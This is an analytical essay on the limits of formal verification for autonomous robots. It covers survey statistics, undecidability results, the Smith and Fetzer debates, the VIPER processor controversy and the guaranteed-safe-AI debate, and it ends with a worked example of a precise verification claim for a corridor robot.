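*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveys research published from 2007 to 2024. It covers 181 papers, selected from 20,764 search results in three databases by removing duplicates, filtering by keyword and reading what remained. It includes only robots that can move around, so it leaves out fixed arms.

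| Method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 |
| Run-time verification | 24 |
| Theorem proving | 18 |
| Synthesis of plans | 17 |
| Synthesis of controllers | 15 |
| Formal specification only | 6 |

The numbers add up to more than 181 because some papers used several methods. Azaiez and colleagues count 31 papers that combined methods, as the study of the simulated Curiosity rover did. That is 17% of the papers, up from 13% in an earlier survey, though the two surveys searched differently. Run-time verification has become much more common since 2013. Thirty-one papers, perhaps including some of the same ones, applied formal methods to a robot with a learned component such as a neural network, with no more than six in any year.

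Model checking also ranked first in the earlier survey, so its lead is probably real. The size of that lead is less certain because the search terms named model checking, run-time verification and theorem proving, which may have favoured them, and the databases covered some publishers much better than others.

The survey doesn't classify papers by the level of decision they verify. Plan synthesis belongs roughly to the tactical level and controller synthesis to the motor level, but a model-checking paper could be about any of the three levels. The counts therefore can't show whether researchers have neglected one.

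They also don't show how many of the methods anyone has tried on a physical robot. The nearest figure is in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz, 2022), which reviewed 195 studies of testing and verification. Only about 20 had an evaluation in an industrial setting, and three of those used formal verification, on a co-pilot program for aircraft, the household robot Care-O-bot and a component of a self-driving car. An industrial evaluation doesn't always involve a physical robot, however. One of the industrial studies is about a simulator for Mars rover software, while some of the academic ones used real machines. Araujo and colleagues estimate that about half of the academic studies used only small-scale models, which often don't represent real systems. The share of formal methods tried on physical robots is therefore unknown,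 though clearly few have been tried in industry.

Even when the robot is real, the proof may apply to a model that differs from the robot's code. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), the earlier of the two surveys, identifies the step from formal model to program code as a weakness. It found few examples that produced runnable code from a specification, and the connection between specification and code was often unclear. The 1997 check of the Remote Agent had the same weakness. Havelund and colleagues simplified the code informally to build their model, and they acknowledge that the model may have left out some of the code's errors.

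Surveys of practitioners help to explain why the use of formal verification is limited, although none of these surveys is specific to robotics. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), based on 30 interviews in industry and academia, identifies the main obstacles as a lack of expertise, tools that are hard to use and poor performance, which agrees with a 2020 survey of experts. *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) summarises another 2020 survey, in which 216 participants were inclined to use formal methods if they had enough training and tool support. That survey measured willingness rather than use, and its respondents were probably more interested in formal methods than the average robot engineer.

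A shortage of experts in formal methods was a constraint. *The HACMS program* cites a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 worldwide. Language models that write proofs could ease this shortage, but they would help less with the drivers, specifications and physical assumptions, where most of the faults in this section arose or could arise.

### What safety rules ask for

Robot safety rules mostly require risk assessment and evidence that protective functions work. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218 (revised in 2025), requires manufacturers and integrators to identify hazards, reduce the risks and show that functions such as the emergency stop are reliable enough. The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, also starts from the manufacturer's risk assessment, and it requires an outside assessment of certain safety components that use machine learning.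 Neither requires a formal proof of what a robot decides to do. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends formal methods for software at level 4, the highest of its safety levels, but the safety functions of industrial robots usually need only level 2. Azaiez and colleagues mention that some standards can require formal methods, but they don't name a robot standard that does. In practice, much of the evidence comes from testing. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a review of software testing in robotics, describes rigorous safety validation, often under strict industry standards, as necessary for robots that work near people. A manufacturer could therefore comply with these rules without proving anything about how its robot chooses between delivering coffee and recharging, as long as it has dealt with the hazards that a bad choice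 creates.

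## The limits of the claim that every decision is verified

A manufacturer that goes beyond the safety rules and claims to verify every decision faces two kinds of limit. First, theorems about computation show that no algorithm can answer certain questions in general. Second, a proof applies to a description of the robot, which may not match the physical robot that the claim is about.

### What no checker can do

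The broadest limit is Rice's theorem (1953). If a property concerns only what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can decide, for every possible control program, whether it will ever command the corridor robot to move faster than 0.3 metres a second. For any program Q, a controller can be written that keeps the robot still while it runs Q, then commands 1 metre a second. This controller breaks the limit if and only if Q finishes, so a checker that worked for every controller could also determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

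The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always answers and is never wrong, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. The corridor robot's goal-selecting program has five rules and two perceptions, so a model checker can search all its states. For richer programs, a checker can answer "unknown" and treat this as a rejection, though it will then reject some safe programs. A run-time check avoids the problem because it covers only one state and one command.

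Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to real robots, because it assumes unlimited memory. But even one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, which is too many to check one by one.

For hybrid systems, which combine a program with continuous motion, the basic question is reachability, or whether the system can get from its starting state to a given bad one. No algorithm can answer this for all hybrid systems, even if every quantity changes at a constant rate. This is because a distance can store a whole number of any size. If a distance of 1/2ⁿ metres represents n, halving the distance adds one and doubling it subtracts one. A few such quantities are enough to imitate any computer program, so a general method for predicting collisions would also solve Turing's halting problem.

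Representing the number 40 would already require a distance of about a hundredth of an atom's width, so no physical robot could do this. The theorem limits what engineers can calculate from their equations. Mitsch and colleagues got around this limit by having people supply the loop invariant, since checking a proposed invariant is much easier than finding one. Reachable-set calculations cover only the next fraction of a second and include too many states, so the robot sometimes stops unnecessarily.

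When the model is finite, algorithms exist for model checking and synthesis, but they may take too long. The time for model checking grows in proportion to the number of states and, in the worst case, exponentially with the length of the temporal-logic formula. For synthesis, the worst case is doubly exponential in the formula's length, and no algorithm can avoid that. If these factors were exactly 2ⁿ and 2^(2ⁿ) for a formula of length n, a formula of length 6 would multiply the work by 64 for model checking and by about 18 quintillion for synthesis. GR(1) avoids the doubly exponential growth by restricting the form of the specification. Checking one finished plan is easier still, because the time grows only in proportion to the length of the plan multiplied by the length of the formula.

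### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the warning program correct would not have helped. The proof would have compared the program with a specification, and both would have relied on a model of the sky that left out the moon.

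Logic can establish how a program relates to a model, but Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world. Smith wanted to replace the term "correctness" with "relative consistency", and called the usual term "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

A specification can also fail to express what people meant. In Smith's example, a program has to find two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, it can return 1 and 14. If the programmer then excludes 1, the program can return −1 and −14.

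Some of Smith's points are out of date. In 1985, verification could handle programs of up to several hundred lines, but people have since verified much longer ones, such as the seL4 kernel. But Smith's argument about models doesn't depend on program length. Like the station at Thule, the corridor robot on its wet floor has a correct program and a model that left out something important.

Smith's argument also applies to simulation. A simulator is also a model, so a simulated test shows whether the program fits the model, but not whether the model is accurate. Many of the success rates reported for robots come from simulators.

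Smith saw feedback as a partial remedy. An industrial robot that grips a wheel on a conveyor belt can use force sensors to check how well its model matched reality. But a robot can learn this way only from mistakes that people can tolerate, such as spilling coffee, and not from running into a child.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom egdaylight quotes, writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If so, checking programs against their requirements would prevent few accidents. It can still prevent other failures, such as the deadlock that stopped the Remote Agent, which was an ordinary programming error.

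### Programs as physical causes

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, makes the more radical claim that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He argues that people can establish facts about an algorithm by deduction because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and only experience can show what that process will do.

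For the corridor robot, v² ≤ 2ad is either true or false for any values of v, a and d. But the processor compares the two sides using voltages, and a failing transistor can produce the wrong answer.

The article provoked furious replies. One letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, accuses Fetzer of misrepresenting the field, which it says does not aim at an absolute guarantee. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports a calmer answer from three verification researchers. They argue that physical logic gates behave so much like their mathematical models that the difference is unimportant, and that anyone who rejects such models would have to reject physics too.

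Their answer works well for the processor but badly for the brakes. A logic gate hardly ever departs from its model, but a freshly mopped floor can halve the robot's deceleration. Engineers therefore have to measure how far each component departs from its model.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the literal claim of impossibility. If a specification is logically true, every running program trivially satisfies it. "The robot stops or it does not" is such a specification. Ladkin is right, but showing that a robot meets a specification of this kind has no practical value.

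Barwise treats verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits, and he calls confusing the model with the world the "Fallacy of Identification". He also distinguishes a correct program, which carries out its algorithm, from a correct system, which does its intended job among real people and objects. Proving a system correct also requires modelling its users and surroundings, which he considers far harder than modelling the computer.

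This seems the best reply to Fetzer, because it makes the disagreement practical. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that every assumption needs attention, though not necessarily a proof. For instance, proofs about secure systems typically assume unbreakable encryption. A technician with a tape measure may be enough to check the assumption about the corridor robot's brakes.

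### A processor sold with a proof

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence research station, designed VIPER, a 32-bit processor for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. In 1987 Charter Technologies, which sold development tools for the chip, advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, explains what had been proved. Cohn had done the main proofs at the University of Cambridge. The evidence for the links between one description of the chip and the next looked like this:

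| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From the effect of each instruction to the major steps that carry it out | Machine-checked proof, which did not examine the arithmetic |
| From the effect of each instruction to a block diagram of the processor | Unfinished proof |
| From the block diagram to the logic gates | Simulation with selected test patterns |
| From the logic gates to the chip | Tests |

The top-level specification also left out what happens when an operator resets the processor, or when the memory fails to respond and the processor halts. Halting was a safety feature, but a proof that the processor met that specification could not cover it.

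Turning the block diagram into logic required some guesswork. Cohn's first version swapped two line names but still led to plausible results, and Cohn noticed the mistake only during an unsystematic inspection.

Cohn also found minor errors in the more abstract descriptions, but the manufactured chips didn't seem to have them. The manufacturers had apparently worked from different documents, and production had started before Cohn's work did. The chips might therefore also lack properties proved of the verified description, which weakens the advertisement's claim.

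In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, a review for NASA, Brock and Hunt (1991) found insufficient evidence that the gate-level design had been proved correct. They also found that nobody had shown that the specified "addition" matches ordinary addition of signed or unsigned numbers. If the corridor robot had run on a VIPER, an engineer could not have used the specification to prove that the robot's program adds two distances correctly. In the report's foreword, VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, accepts that claiming a "proof" of a physical device isn't justified in strictly mathematical terms.

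*User Threatens Court Action Over MoD Chip* (Hill, 1990) reports that the chip's first commercial user, Teknis International Railroad Systems of Adelaide, threatened legal action for alleged misrepresentation. In 1991 Charter sued the ministry for allegedly misrepresenting the chip's capabilities and market, which the ministry denied. Charter then went into liquidation, and no court ruled on what "proof" had meant.

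In May 1991 a defence minister told Parliament that theoreticians disagreed about whether VIPER was "proved" but that nobody had found errors in its design (Hansard, 1991). The minister's statement is consistent with Cohn's findings only if "design" excludes the formal descriptions, which the proofs were about.

MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, sees the controversy as evidence of fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". Part of the problem was simply that the advertisement claimed a proof that covered the chip, when Cohn's proofs stopped above the gate level.

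### Can anyone guarantee what happens in the world?

A similar argument is now going on about AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that controlling very capable AI systems will require proving them safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

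Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that formal verification only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking how likely it is.

The corridor robot shows how a quantitative guarantee can fail even when the verifier's arithmetic is correct. Suppose the world model puts the chance of a wet floor at 1 in 1,000 trips and the chance that somebody steps in front of the robot at 1 in 100. If these are independent, both happen on 1 trip in 100,000. But floors are often wet because a cleaner is mopping them. If somebody steps out on half of the trips with a wet floor, both happen on 1 trip in 2,000, which is 50 times as often.

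A list of things that could go wrong might well have included the cleaner. But somebody would then have to work out how much room the robot needs, and Mitsch and colleagues' theorem does that better than a discussion would. As with Dinh and Holvoet's drone, people can at least criticize a written assumption.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a network with billions of weights is far too large to verify, especially since its rounded arithmetic doesn't behave like arithmetic with real numbers. With a shield, the corridor robot could still use such a network.

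The other objection is to using AI only to build verified tools, rather than letting it act. A user could ask such a tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and repeat the request in a loop. For example, a few lines of code could send the output of a verified route planner straight to the corridor robot's wheels. The proof that the planner finds the shortest route would still be valid, but it wouldn't rule out a collision on the way.

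Other critics point out that a buyer also has to know that their machine matches the one described in the proof. The corridor robot could run the verified program but have tyres that don't match the proof's assumptions. Its owner would need to check the software version and inspect the brakes regularly, and these checks are not formal proofs.

Omohundro replies that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. He adds that the fundamental laws governing everyday matter are known and that engineers have formal models for their own fields. Engineers can often prove limits on behaviour, he says, without simulating every detail. Conservation of energy, for example, limits how a pendulum can move at any future time. He also wants infrastructure to refuse requests from an AI system unless the system supplies a proof that it is following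 the rules.

The braking theorem and VeriPhy's monitors support part of this reply. But physics gives the form of the equation, not the current friction of a particular floor or the walking speed of a particular person. Omohundro's examples are also mostly about computer hardware, cryptography and other infrastructure, where designers control much more of the surroundings than they do in an office corridor.

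### Young's limits on specifications

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), a three-page summary of ongoing work, presents two results about specifications. One concerns the problem an AI system faces in determining whether its interpretation of an instruction is consistent. Even a simplified version of this problem, in which each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, is NP-complete, like the verification of neural networks.

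Young calls this barrier "provably intractable", which is too strong. If P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, NP-completeness implies that some cases are hard, but many are still easy. If an order to the corridor robot contains ten ambiguous terms with two meanings each, a computer can try all 1,024 combinations in well under a second. A consistent interpretation may still be the wrong one, which is a worse problem for the person who gave the order.

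Young's other result is about concepts such as "harm". Let O be whether something really is harmful and I what the specification says about it. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about O, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of it the specification removes. Young's theorem is that if H(O) > 0, then

I(O; I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains.

As stated, the theorem needs a further assumption. If O were a fair coin toss and the specification always gave the right result, both sides of the inequality would equal one bit. The inequality is strict only if the specification leaves some cases unsettled, which is close to what the theorem is meant to establish. Young appears to derive this assumption from the premise that harm is external to the system and ambiguous. That premise is plausible for "harm" but not for a precise condition such as "faster than 0.3 metres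 a second".

The quantities are still useful. Suppose half of the corridor robot's passes disturb somebody, and the rule "keep one metre away" agrees with people's judgement 90% of the time, both for passes that disturb somebody and for passes that don't. Then H(O) is 1 bit and the rule removes 0.53 bits of that uncertainty, so the ratio that Young proposes as a measure of alignment is 0.53. This ratio treats all errors alike, although a needless detour is much less serious than knocking somebody over.

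Young's remedy is hardware that limits speed, force and reach whatever the software does, as a circuit breaker limits current. A 20-kilogram corridor robot has 10 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre a second but only 0.9 at 0.3. If its motors could not exceed 0.3 metres a second on a level floor, even a malicious program could not make it hit somebody with more energy than that. At that speed a 240-metre delivery would take over 13 minutes, and the robot could still spill hot coffee. But the limit is probably the most dependable protection against severe injuries, because it relies on few assumptions.

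### When proofs become cheap

Proofs like the one for seL4 took years of expert work. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, and engineers don't have to trust the system that wrote them. This removes one of the main reasons engineers verify so little.

A manufacturer could repeat the proofs after every software update. This matters because the code that made the Remote Agent fail was written after the check. The manufacturer could also prove things that engineers usually take on trust, such as the translation of a model into code. The problem with addition that Brock and Hunt complained about would take little work to solve. Engineers could even try to prove that the guarantees for a robot's three levels fit together, a proof that is still missing.

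Rice's theorem still applies when proofs become quick to produce, and a proof that assumes a dry floor still doesn't cover a wet one. An engineer who gets a proof in an hour still has to measure the robot's braking in each corridor. Each specification also takes as long to read as before, and there will be more of them. As with LEAP's intervals, someone has to check that the system hasn't made a proof easier by assuming more, preferably before seeing whether the proof succeeds.

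### Three meanings of "every decision is verified"

The claim can mean any of these:

1. Every command passed some check before the robot carried it out.
2. Every check is sound for its model, so any command it accepts meets the specification wherever the assumptions hold.
3. The model and its assumptions held every time.

A log file can show that every command passed a check, but a checker that accepts everything would produce the same log. Showing that a check is sound takes a proof, like the one for VeriPhy's monitors. If all three statements are true, the robot met its specification in the world, though the specification may not have been a good one.

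No proof finished before deployment can establish that the assumptions held, because this depends on each day's floors, sensors and people. Suppose they hold with a probability of 0.99999 at each decision, independently of all the other decisions. Over an eight-hour day, that gives:

| Rate of decisions | Decisions in 8 hours | Expected failures | Chance of a day without any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 an hour (strategic) | 24 | 0.00024 | 99.98% |
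| 1 a second (tactical) | 28,800 | 0.29 | 75% |
| 10 a second (motor) | 288,000 | 2.9 | 6% |

A failure rate that seems excellent for one decision is therefore poor for a motor controller. At 10 decisions a second, a 99% chance of a day without failures requires that the assumptions fail no more than about once in 29 million decisions. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would require the robot to work for about 300 days without a failure.

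The assumption of independence is probably false here, because a wet floor stays wet for a while, so failures come in clusters. If they came in runs of 1,000 consecutive decisions, with the same overall rate, the chance of a day without failures would be 99.7% instead of 6%. But a day with failures would include at least 100 seconds during which the guarantee didn't apply.

Extra sensors help less when failures have a common cause. Kershaw makes this point about computers in the foreword to Brock and Hunt's report, explaining that duplicate channels are usually assumed to fail independently, but that a shared design fault can make them all fail together.

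The calculation gives the number of decisions made without a guarantee. The number of injuries should be much lower, because a failed assumption does not always cause an accident. On most trips along a wet corridor, for example, nobody steps in front of the robot.

### A claim from the industry

Marino (2026), in *Why AIC is the only path to certifiable robotics*, argues that robot makers will have to abandon end-to-end neural networks. Marino's company, QBI-CORE, develops an approach called artificial integrated cognition (AIC). According to Marino, AIC uses physics-based, mathematically bounded components that expose their internal state before acting, and provides "formal verification paths".

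The article doesn't name any verified property. It gives no model, assumptions, proof or test results, and mentions no robot that runs the software. "Certifiable" is a prediction about what an assessor could do one day, so the article doesn't even claim that every command passes a check.

Marino is right that when one network does everything from camera image to motor command, investigators have trouble finding out which part failed. But a shield can still check the network's commands, so it doesn't follow that such networks are "fundamentally incompatible" with regulated uses, as Marino writes. The EU's AI Act, which Marino cites, requires measures such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, but it doesn't prohibit neural networks or require formal proofs. A physics-based controller would also need the right value for its brakes.

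The claims for LEAP are much easier to assess than those in Marino's article, because Fan and colleagues list what LEAP's certificates exclude and Marino's article has no comparable list. A buyer can ask who has checked each exclusion.

### Words that a buyer could check

Cohn recommends that anyone who calls a system "verified" should also state which behaviours the proof leaves out, how detailed the model is and what it assumes about normal operation. A robot that moves among people needs two additions: the conditions in which it may operate, and what happens when an assumption fails. For the corridor robot's motor level, a usable claim could read:

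- Property: If the robot collides with a person it has detected, the robot is stationary at that moment. A machine-checked proof establishes this for a model of the robot's motion and braking program, version 3.2.
- Assumptions: The brakes deliver at least 2 metres per second squared, the program decides at least every 0.1 seconds, people move at no more than 1.5 metres a second, and measured positions and speeds are correct.
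- Operating conditions: Dry, level floors on the second and third storeys of one named building, during office hours.
- Monitoring: The robot compares its deceleration with the braking command at every stop, and separate hardware cuts the motor power if a decision is late. After a failed brake test, the robot stays where it is until a technician releases it. Nothing monitors whether the robot detects everybody, and weak brakes go unnoticed until the robot next uses them.
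- Not covered: The choice of goals and routes, stairs, and the coffee.
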